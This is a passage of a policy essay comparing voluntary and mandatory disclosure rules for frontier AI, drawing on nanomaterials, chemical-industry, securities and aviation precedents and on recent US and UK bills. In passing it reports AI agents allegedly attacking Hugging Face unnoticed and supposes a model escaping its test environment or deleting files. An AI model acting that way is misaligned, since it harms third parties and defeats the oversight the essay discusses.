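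An authority could also assume the worst about untested models. If it treated every untested model in the example as a 10, a developer would bear costs of €10 million without a test and €5.5 million on average with one. Testing would save €4.5 million, enough for all 20 developers to buy it, even with a duty to disclose. But a small company with a harmless model and no money for tests would face the heaviest precautions.

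Full liability for harm could make the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure less important. If a firm has to compensate its customers for every injury, they don't need to know the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the two systems then work equally well. Liability for negligence doesn't have this effect, because a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing and its customers bear any remaining risk. Grossman makes a related argument about warranties. If a machine is worth €10,000 when it works and €4,000 when it breaks down, a warranty that pays €6,000 protects the buyer even if the seller discloses nothing about the machine's quality.

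Liability could work in this way for Larch 2's errors in a customer's software. It would work much less well for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns and no payment can compensate the dead. The authority would therefore still need to know about the risk in advance.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company that has broken a rule or caused an incident has a reason to hide it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show how an authority can get companies to report themselves without making violations more attractive. It sets the penalty for companies that report themselves equal to, or slightly below, the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet.

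Suppose an authority supervises 100 companies and 30 of them break a rule. It inspects ten companies at random, at €1 million each, and fines each violator it finds €50 million. A company that breaks the rule therefore pays €5 million on average, which is 10% of €50 million. The authority spends €10 million on inspections and finds about three of the 30 violators.

The authority then announces that any company that reports its own violation will pay €5 million and escape inspection. Breaking the rule still costs €5 million on average, so companies are no more likely to do it. But the 30 violators now lose nothing on average by reporting, and they gain if the authority sets the penalty slightly lower. If they all report, the authority needs to inspect only one in ten of the remaining 70 companies, which costs €7 million. It saves €3 million and learns about all 30 violations. Companies that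 dislike risk have a further reason to report, because they can replace a small chance of an enormous fine with a moderate fine they can plan for.

The offer works only if the authority keeps inspecting companies that report nothing. If it cut inspections to one company in 50, the expected fine for hiding a violation would fall to €1 million, and nobody would volunteer to pay €5 million. The maximum fine should also stay high, because the authority can then deter violations just as well with fewer inspections.

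Companies might also report a minor violation to hide a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to inspect companies that report minor violations too, but less often than those that report nothing. Suppose a company that reports itself pays €2 million for a minor violation and €5 million for a serious one, while a company caught lying pays €50 million in total. A company that hides a serious violation by reporting a minor one pays €2 million and risks another €48 million. If the authority inspects one in 16 of the companies that report minor violations, this risk costs €3 million on average. The total is then €5 million, the same as the penalty for reporting the serious violation, so the company gains nothing by lying.

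AI incident reporting could use the same principle, and several industries already have versions of it. A developer could face a much smaller penalty for promptly reporting its model's unauthorised actions than for concealing them. The British data-protection regulator's sandbox offers something similar on a small scale.

Lower penalties for self-reporting cannot help when a company doesn't know what its own models have done, as California alleges was true of OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. In the numerical example, a company that never looks for violations expects to pay €5 million for each one, the same as a company that finds and reports it, so it has no reason to spend money on monitoring. If an authority reduced the penalty for self-reporting to €4 million, a company would save €1 million on each violation it found and reported. But breaking the rule would then also cost a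 monitoring company €1 million less, so the authority would give up some deterrence in exchange for better information.

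## What happened when other industries relied on voluntary disclosure?

Where regulators or researchers have checked the results, voluntary schemes in other industries mostly attracted few reports or did little to change their members' behavior. The main success, an American aviation scheme, offers participants relief from penalties that exist only because other rules are mandatory.

### Two voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

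Nanomaterials are probably the closest parallel to frontier AI, because regulators were asking companies about a new technology whose risks nobody understood well. These substances have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. At this scale a familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive, which makes it useful but may also create new dangers.

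Britain first tried voluntary reporting for nanomaterials. The environment department said there was "very little evidence" about the risks, so it could not easily judge whether existing controls were enough (Defra, 2006). Its scheme opened in September 2006 and closed two years later with 11 submissions, according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009), a blog post from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Nine came from industry and two from academia.

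The EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. In the basic part, companies reported what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards and uses, and who might be exposed to it. In the in-depth part, they would sponsor new tests. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By 8 December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Four companies had joined the in-depth part.

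Nobody had a complete list of nanomaterials on the market, so the EPA estimated what was missing from the submissions. It compared them with a database of materials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. Across the three sources, it found 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them, and for 13 of those 28 the companies had reported only research uses. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, and when the EPA counted each form separately, it estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported.

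This estimate is rough because the databases included foreign suppliers and some products outside the programme's scope, which exaggerates the gap, but left out products whose makers didn't advertise their nanoscale ingredients. Even if the EPA had estimated the market at twice its true size, companies would have left about 80% of it unreported.

Most of the submissions described a material's properties, its uses and the company's safety precautions. Very few included the studies the EPA most needed, on whether the material was toxic and what became of it in the environment. AI vendors' voluntary fact sheets have a similar gap.

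The EPA nevertheless called the programme a success, partly because it had helped the agency find several companies that should have filed compulsory notices about their carbon nanotubes. Other companies may have seen that as a reason not to volunteer information. The agency also concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

The programme might have done better if companies had expected mandatory rules to follow. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, wrote that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the EPA three years earlier to prepare such rules as a backstop and to limit the basic part of the programme to six months. The agency did neither, so companies that ignored the invitation had little reason to expect mandatory rules soon. The result is strong evidence against an open-ended voluntary scheme, but weaker evidence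 against a short one with a law ready to follow.

### When nanomaterial reporting became compulsory

The voluntary programme ended in December 2009, and the mandatory rule did not appear until January 2017. EPA (2017) justified the rule by citing the gaps the programme had left and the estimate that companies had reported only about 10% of the materials. EDF (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government.

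Under the rule, which took effect that August, a company must normally report at least 135 days before it starts making or processing a new form of nanomaterial. *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to report what it knows or can reasonably find out, including production volumes, workers' exposure and health effects. It doesn't require new tests, and it exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million.

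EPA has received few reports. In 2020 it expected about 285 respondents a year, according to its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. By May 2025 it had received 90 notifications in total, only one of them in the previous twelve months, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026).

On those figures, the mandatory rule brought in less over nearly eight years than the voluntary programme did in eleven months. But the comparison is unfair, because companies did not have to repeat what they had told the voluntary programme, and the rule excludes materials they had already reported to the EPA as new chemicals. It is harder to explain why the total fell so far short of the agency's forecast. The market may have been smaller than the EPA thought, or companies may have decided the rule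 didn't apply to them.

An older requirement has produced more than the 2017 rule. Any company that wants to make a chemical that isn't on the official US inventory must first submit it to the EPA for review. Since 2005 the agency has received almost 300 of these notices for nanoscale materials, and it has used the reviews to limit uses, require respirators and order tests. A company has a reason to answer the EPA's questions because it needs the review before it can start production. Under the 2017 rule, companies get nothing in return for their information.

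In France, the problem was the quality of the data. Since 2013 the country has required manufacturers, importers and distributors to declare any nanomaterial they handle in quantities above 100 grams a year, and by 2017 they had filed 52,000 reports. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020), an assessment by the French health and safety agency that manages the register, found that 90% of the data on characteristics such as size and surface charge was unusable. Only 10% of the data gave correct information on use. ANSES blamed the flexibility companies had been allowed from the start, and suggested ending exemptions and verifying the data.

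The British scheme failed because of low participation. The French law solved that problem, but the regulator received many forms it could not use. California's confidential summaries of internal AI use could also prove unusable, since nobody has to audit them.

### Responsible Care

A voluntary scheme can also have many members and achieve little. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. America's Chemical Manufacturers Association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as preventing pollution and talking to local communities. Every member had to sign up. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes. Responsible Care was more a pledge about conduct than a disclosure scheme, so it is most comparable to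 AI companies' safety frameworks.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and line of business. They then checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

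Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable companies before the programme started, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that the programme was vulnerable to opportunism because a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so something else about the members might explain the difference. In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this and found a worse result. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

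In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists also found that membership prevented an estimated three or so accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI developer's voluntary promises should be most reliable for failures that also hurt the developer, such as a model deleting the company's files, and least reliable for failures that mainly harm other people.

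Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law has required American factories to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. AI has no equivalent, so the researchers who scored companies on their White House commitments had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

### The 1964 extension of financial disclosure

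Since 1934, American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to publish regular financial reports. Companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of an exchange, could choose what to reveal. In 1964 Congress extended the requirement to the larger of these companies, which let economists compare firms newly required to report with similar firms that already had to.

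Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, measured what investors thought of the change. They matched over-the-counter companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. If an over-the-counter share rose by 25% while its listed match rose by 10%, the extra 15 points would be an "abnormal return". (The actual calculation also adjusts for other known influences on share prices.)

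Between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect, the companies that had to change most earned abnormal returns of 11.5% to 22.1%. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, its shares gained about 3.5%. Investors evidently thought that companies would be worth more to them under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory that sellers voluntarily disclose everything. If shareholders valued the information so highly, managers could have raised the share price by publishing it earlier. The economists suggest that mandatory disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, which some managers presumably had not wanted. Unlike a voluntary report, a law can also bind a company to publish again in a bad year.

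The study is a limited guide to policy because some of the shareholders' gain may have been a transfer from company insiders, and the economists could not determine how much. Evidence on the original 1934 law is also less favourable. George Benston (1973) compared companies that had already been disclosing their sales with companies that had not, and found no measurable benefit to investors from the new requirement. The results differ partly because the 1934 law covered a different group of companies, which were listed on exchanges and already published a good deal of information.

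### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The best case for voluntary disclosure in any industry is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a reporting scheme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up in 1975. The FAA soon handed the work to NASA, which had the expertise and no power to punish pilots.

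Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA. NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details and add selected reports to a public database. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

People who report mistakes get a second protection that is worth more to them. If a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and a controller notices, the FAA can suspend the pilot's licence. But if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally record the violation but waive the penalty. The mistake must have been unintentional, with no accident or crime involved, and the pilot must not have had another violation in the previous five years.

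NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. These counts don't measure how common any mistake is, because people choose what to report and the promise of a waived penalty attracts some kinds of report more than others. The reports are valuable mainly because they explain why a mistake happened, which radar data cannot show.

Aviation's voluntary reporting system supplements mandatory rules. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval of a new airliner's design and must report certain failures within 24 hours of identifying them. Airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and some serious incidents. Voluntary reports cover near misses and small errors that these rules don't require anyone to report.

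Pilots also want the protection only because the FAA can suspend their licences. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves work on the same principle, and they too require a penalty to begin with. If Larch 2 deleted a customer's files and the developer fixed the fault before anyone noticed, the developer might have broken no law. A promise not to punish the developer would then give it no reason to report the fault.

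### Proposals to copy this for AI

Several researchers want a similar system for "adverse events" involving AI, meaning harms and near misses that come to light after release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares the design of 11 systems, including those for aviation, drugs, vaccines and cybersecurity.

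One proposal would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. The main AI developers would have to report severe events on a short list, such as security breaches, failures that endanger safety and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Regulators would review the list as the technology changed. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. A broader requirement might overwhelm officials with trivial reports, while purely voluntary systems miss events even when they protect the people who report.

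Where possible, reports would go through existing channels. A hospital would report a failure in an AI medical device to the Food and Drug Administration, and a pilot would report a failure in a cockpit system to NASA. This saves money and brings in people who know the field, but it isn't obvious which sector's channel would handle a general-purpose model that hacks another company.

Gailmard and colleagues see an advantage in requiring reports when an actual event occurs, because this leaves companies less discretion than rules that ask them to assess their own risks. But the company has to notice the event, and OpenAI allegedly failed to notice when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

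*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, also supported adverse-event reporting. It argues that existing agencies could deal with many AI harms under their present powers if they heard about them, and that reports would reveal where new powers are needed. The two works are not independent endorsements, since Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho contributed to both. California's SB 53 then defined reportable incidents much more narrowly than Gailmard and colleagues suggest. Their category of security breaches would apparently have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the state says SB 53 did not cover it.

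The proposals leave open who would file the reports. In aviation, individuals such as pilots do, and they fear the regulator. An engineer at an AI company who has seen a test go wrong is more likely to fear their employer, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. Immunity from government penalties would not help that engineer, who would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality. The AI Incident Database, which already accepts voluntary reports from the public, offers no formal protections, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

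Such a system would also need a neutral body to receive disclosures. Like NASA, CAISI has technical staff and no power to punish, but people might hesitate to confide in it if its staff report informally to the White House.

### How far the comparisons hold

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, whereas the EPA faced hundreds of possible nanomaterial companies that it could not identify. Voluntary disclosure should therefore work better in AI, because an authority can see who has stayed silent and call them. A duty to disclose would also be cheaper to enforce. But having so few developers makes the aviation reporting system much harder to copy, because reports would be easier to trace. Thousands of people could have reported an airliner captain's mistake, but perhaps six companies could have reported that an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and rivals would quickly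 guess which one did.

The small number of AI developers also limits research. King and Lenox could compare members and non-members across thousands of facilities, but nobody will be able to run a comparable study on a dozen developers, most of which have signed the same pledges.

AI also changes faster than any of these industries did. The EPA took eight years to go from its interim report to a mandatory rule. ChatGPT is only four years old, so a similar delay in AI would have outlasted several generations of models. The American rule requires only one report on each form of a nanomaterial because its properties stay much the same after it is reported. But an AI model can gain abilities after release when someone connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it, so a single report before launch would soon be out of date.

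The largest difference between AI and finance may be measurement. Accountants had shared standards for calculating profits well before 1964, and auditors could check the figures. Factories can measure or estimate their emissions in pounds, but AI developers have no agreed unit for a dangerous capability. France's reporting requirement for nanomaterials is a better guide to AI. Companies had to report physical quantities such as particle size, which are easier to define than a model's skill at virology, yet the authority could not use most of what they sent. A legal duty that worked for company accounts could therefore work less well for AI without testing standards and people to check the results.

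The people who benefit from disclosure differ too. The shareholders who valued the 1964 law owned the companies it applied to, so disclosure and profit were roughly aligned. Information about whether a model could help make a pathogen mostly protects people who own no shares in its developer. A rise in share prices in 1964 is therefore weak evidence about whether AI investors would welcome a duty to disclose.

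The aviation system depends on people being able to act on a warning. If several pilots report the same confusing instruction, the FAA can change it before the next flight, and it can also ground an aircraft type. A developer can do something similar with a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights or a thief has copied them. For those models, reports after release can warn other developers and help people prepare, but only information that arrives before release could lead anyone to withhold the weights.

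## Why do critics call voluntary disclosure insufficient, and what do its defenders answer?

Critics argue that voluntary disclosure relies on the goodwill of companies that compete with one another and may have something to hide. Defenders answer that laws are slow, make companies more guarded and could drive the best models out of a country that has no leading developers of its own. Support for binding rules extends beyond campaigners. By December 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were asking governments for such rules, while Britain's business secretary was arguing against them.

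### Companies that stay out or change their minds

Any company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, and companies with the most alarming test results have the most reason to decline. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The American senator Adam Schiff raised a similar concern about proposals to place independent monitors inside AI companies, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was needed to make every company accept such monitors.

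Defenders can reply that a developer that refuses to cooperate is easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. xAI, which was criticized in 2025 for its overdue safety framework, had signed a testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026. This kind of pressure probably works best on American companies that want good relations with Washington. It would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no office in the country, but a law would also be hard to enforce against that developer.

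A company that joins can also weaken its promises later, and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if every developer reserves the same right, the least careful one can lead the rest to weaken their safeguards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, describes a race between companies and countries that is "being run without rules". If a law bound all competitors, a company could no longer use a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse to relax its own.

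Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a promise, for instance when a test has become too easy to be informative. Even a disclosure law may not stop them from changing it for bad reasons. California's, for example, lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes a justification.

### Authorities that know about a danger but cannot act

The Commons committee objects that nothing guarantees action when public testers and a company assess a model differently. If British testers concluded that Larch 2 could help an amateur grow a pathogen and its maker disagreed, the institute could repeat its warning, but the company could still launch the model. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

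The AI Security Institute itself has not asked for that power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not want to "mandate requirements" and offers to help developers establish good practice, which could later inform formal standards. There is a sensible case for this restraint, because developers have given the institute models with their safeguards off and let it attack unfinished defences, and they might have shared less with a body that could ban their products.

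One solution is to leave testing with the institute and give the power to act to a different body, much as NASA collects pilots' reports and the FAA enforces the rules. It is hard to decide what the testers may pass on, because developers will treat them as the regulator if they share everything, but the regulator may never hear about the pathogen if they share nothing. NASA's scheme makes an exception for accidents and crimes, and an AI scheme could make one for severe dangers, but developers would then be most guarded about those dangers.

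### Reassurance without a change in conduct

A pledge may also calm the public and lawmakers while companies carry on as before. This is part of the complaint in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous American policy outline from November, which objects that a few powerful developers write their own safety rules with almost no oversight. The outline contrasts this with weapons manufacturing, where the Pentagon stations staff inside contractors' plants to watch the work. Senator Schiff compares it with social media, where he believes Congress left companies to regulate themselves and failed.

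The record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme supports the critics' complaint. The evidence about AI is weaker, and defenders can point to the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed after British tests.

Both sides want the public to trust AI. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual British labour productivity growth, but it expects people and businesses to hold back from using AI if they don't trust it. A pledge is an easy way to earn trust. But if one company breaks its pledge, the public may lose trust in careful companies too, because outsiders cannot tell which pledges are sound.

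### Speed and expertise

Legislation is slow even when lawmakers are in a hurry. The SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill discussed below, would give the government emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In a similar period, about 17 months, OpenAI went from launching GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model, to finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

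Testers and developers can change a voluntary arrangement as soon as they agree to, which matters because the risks change. The AI Security Institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so a law that covered only a model's release would already miss some of them.

But the institute also says that AI's progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, so voluntary practice has fallen behind too. A legislature can partly address this by writing a general duty into law and letting a regulator update the details, as New York has begun to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, similarly proposes that governments set the safeguards that most people agree on now and strengthen the rules as they learn. The argument from speed is therefore a poor reason to have no statute, though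 it is a good reason to keep a particular virology test out of one.

Defenders also doubt that officials know enough to write good rules. A bad rule can make a company spend its testers' time on a required test that measures nothing important. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* answers that the American government has the necessary knowledge, but that it is spread across many agencies. The paper proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. These levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

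The outline allows six months for this, which seems optimistic. Biosafety levels are based on decades of experience with laboratory infections, but nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an AI system. Microsoft suggests that governments build on the standards the industry is already developing, while keeping authority over what the law requires. That would be faster, but officials who depend on companies to explain the technology may adopt the companies' preferences.

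An agency that lacks expertise would need more skilled staff under voluntary disclosure as well as under mandatory rules. It can't judge the virology test in Larch 2's file if it doesn't know what a good one looks like.

### Candour

Companies may speak more freely when nobody can use their words against them. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit will advise engineers to write less down, so the regulator will learn less. The recruitment-software companies that the ICO audited were open, while OpenAI was allegedly evasive under subpoena in California. Both cases fit this argument, but the comparison is loose because the recruitment companies had volunteered and OpenAI was under investigation.

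The argument's weakness is that a report can be both compulsory and protected. A law can require a company to report an incident and also forbid the authority from using that report as evidence in court. Candour comes from the protection, which a purely voluntary scheme may not provide. Without a legal promise of confidentiality or immunity, another agency might be able to demand the file that a company voluntarily gave a testing institute.

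Keeping a company's report to the authority out of court can disadvantage people the system harms. If Larch 2 miscalculated a child's dose, the family would want to know whether the company had seen the same error in trials. A sensible rule would protect the report but let the family obtain the original trial records.

### Free speech in the United States

American companies have already used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to block disclosure laws. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In August 2024 the federal appeals court covering California held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. The following month the same court sided with X, which had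 objected to telling the state how it defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Governments have more freedom to require companies to disclose facts than opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require lawyers to include certain "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertisements. If that approach applied to AI, a law could probably require the maker of Larch 2 to report that the model found 41 of 60 errors. A statement about whether the remaining risk to society is acceptable looks more like the opinion that troubled the court in NetChoice's case.

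California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty, because developers describe their own thresholds and assessments. A model's skill in virology is also less politically contentious than a platform's definition of hate speech, though a court might still treat a forecast of catastrophe as an opinion.

The free-speech objection applies less to some stricter alternatives. A law that requires a company to run a test or install a filter mainly regulates what the company does, while a disclosure law regulates what it says. A ban on publishing a model's weights could raise a separate free-speech problem, because another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

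### The British dispute over compulsory testing

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, argued on the BBC against legally requiring frontier AI companies to submit to testing. The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, as the Press Association reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

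The argument begins with where the most advanced models appear, first in the United States and later in China. A British law can control what is sold or used in Britain, but a developer could avoid it by keeping its newest model out of the country. Britain would then lose the model's benefits, while the model would still exist and could still be dangerous. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds called that outcome "counterproductive".

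Press reports differ on what kind of law the minister was rejecting. Faisal describes a law to slow frontier AI, whereas Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes one requiring independent tests. The argument is much stronger against a law to slow AI. Britain cannot slow American laboratories by itself, and a developer might well leave a small market rather than delay its work everywhere. But several leading developers already let the British institute test their models, so a legal duty to allow testing would add little burden unless they also had to wait for permission to launch.

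The EU's experience suggests that developers don't automatically leave a market that regulates them. Google delayed Bard's European launch by a month, and most large developers have signed the code of practice under the AI Act. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is far smaller. But the voluntary approach hasn't secured Britain's access to models either. In June 2026 an order from Washington cut British users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks, though Britain had not passed any law.

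Supporters of compulsory testing had already addressed the limits of British jurisdiction. The Commons committee acknowledged in November that American and Chinese firms outside that jurisdiction make most of the leading models, but it still listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It wants Britain to act at home and also wants an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027, when the country holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

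The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had put the case more bluntly when its inquiry opened, saying "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

Microsoft also wants compulsory government testing, before release, of models at what it calls the "true frontier", and cooperation between countries on how to test them. A multinational's support for such testing is some evidence against the fear that developers would leave to avoid it. The evidence is not strong, because Microsoft's own models might fall below that threshold, and the requirement would then apply mostly to other companies.

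### Why a mandatory report may not be enough

A law that requires only disclosure has critics too, many of whom want stricter legislation. Suppose Larch 2's maker truthfully reports that the model can help amateurs grow pathogens and that its filters are weak. Under a pure disclosure law, the maker has complied and can start selling the model. In its list of ten gaps, the Commons committee separates the lack of compulsory incident reporting from the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model.

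The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broader case against relying on disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argued that compulsory disclosures to consumers usually fail because people don't read them or can't use them. This criticism applies less to reports to expert officials, but those officials still need a way to act on what they read.

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that the information lets other people act. A customer can refuse to buy, an attorney general can sue under existing law, and a legislature can see which rule it needs next. This answer is reasonable for faults that appear gradually and can be repaired, but it is much less reassuring when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

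The debate is easier to follow if four remedies are kept apart. The figure of 99% in the table is invented.

| Remedy | What it would require for Larch 2 | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | The company reports the test results and incidents it knows about | Not looking for dangers |
| Duty to test | The company or an outside body measures the model's virology skills | Releasing the model whatever the score |
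| Duty to meet a standard | The model's filters block 99% of dangerous requests | Releasing the model while officials dispute whether it complies |
| Power to stop release | The company waits or withdraws the model if an official or court orders it | Releasing the model if nobody notices the danger in time |

A government can adopt one of these remedies without the others. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two models, although no federal law required their developer to disclose test results. California requires disclosure but sets no safety standard. Some remedies make little sense alone, such as a standard without any test of whether a model meets it. A duty to disclose without a duty to test may even discourage companies from testing their models.

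The power to stop a release is the most effective of the four against an immediate danger, and also the easiest to abuse. A president could delay a company's release for political reasons, as the Center for American Progress fears under the present arrangements. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the risk of abuse, but would not prevent honest mistakes, which could keep a useful model from hospitals or a bank's security team.

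### What the American proposals contain

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on disclosure and auditing, was introduced in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to the larger Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. That summary mentions no power to block a model.

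A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, adds that power. Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further, as does the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws.

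| Proposal | Who tests or examines | Binding safety standards | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | None at federal level | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for a licence | Yes; every covered model needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, set by the government | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
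| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Yes, for each level of hazard | None stated |

The SAFE draft would also go beyond the four remedies by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. CAISI could then regulate how companies develop models, well before any release.

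The anonymous framework would give examiners full access to facilities and models, but its outline doesn't specify who could order a halt if they found the safeguards too weak. It would explicitly require defence contractors to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. Those who knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties for the resulting harm.

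Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, presumably the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

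Anthropic's bill and the MONITOR Act differ most over who has to prove what. Suppose tests suggest that Larch 2 might help with a pathogen, but experts disagree. Under a licensing law, the model stays off the market until its maker satisfies the regulator, which will sometimes delay a safe model. Under Anthropic's bill, it goes on sale unless the government can convince a judge that catastrophe is imminent. The government probably could not do that with disputed evidence, so the bill will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model.

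*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft discussed by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. This is apparently the bill associated with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described in October as a long way from a deal. Such a law could give the government more power over releases while removing some of the disclosure duties that states have just created.

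Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised bill by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE draft, which had one Republican backer, was then the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

### A legal minimum with voluntary reports above it

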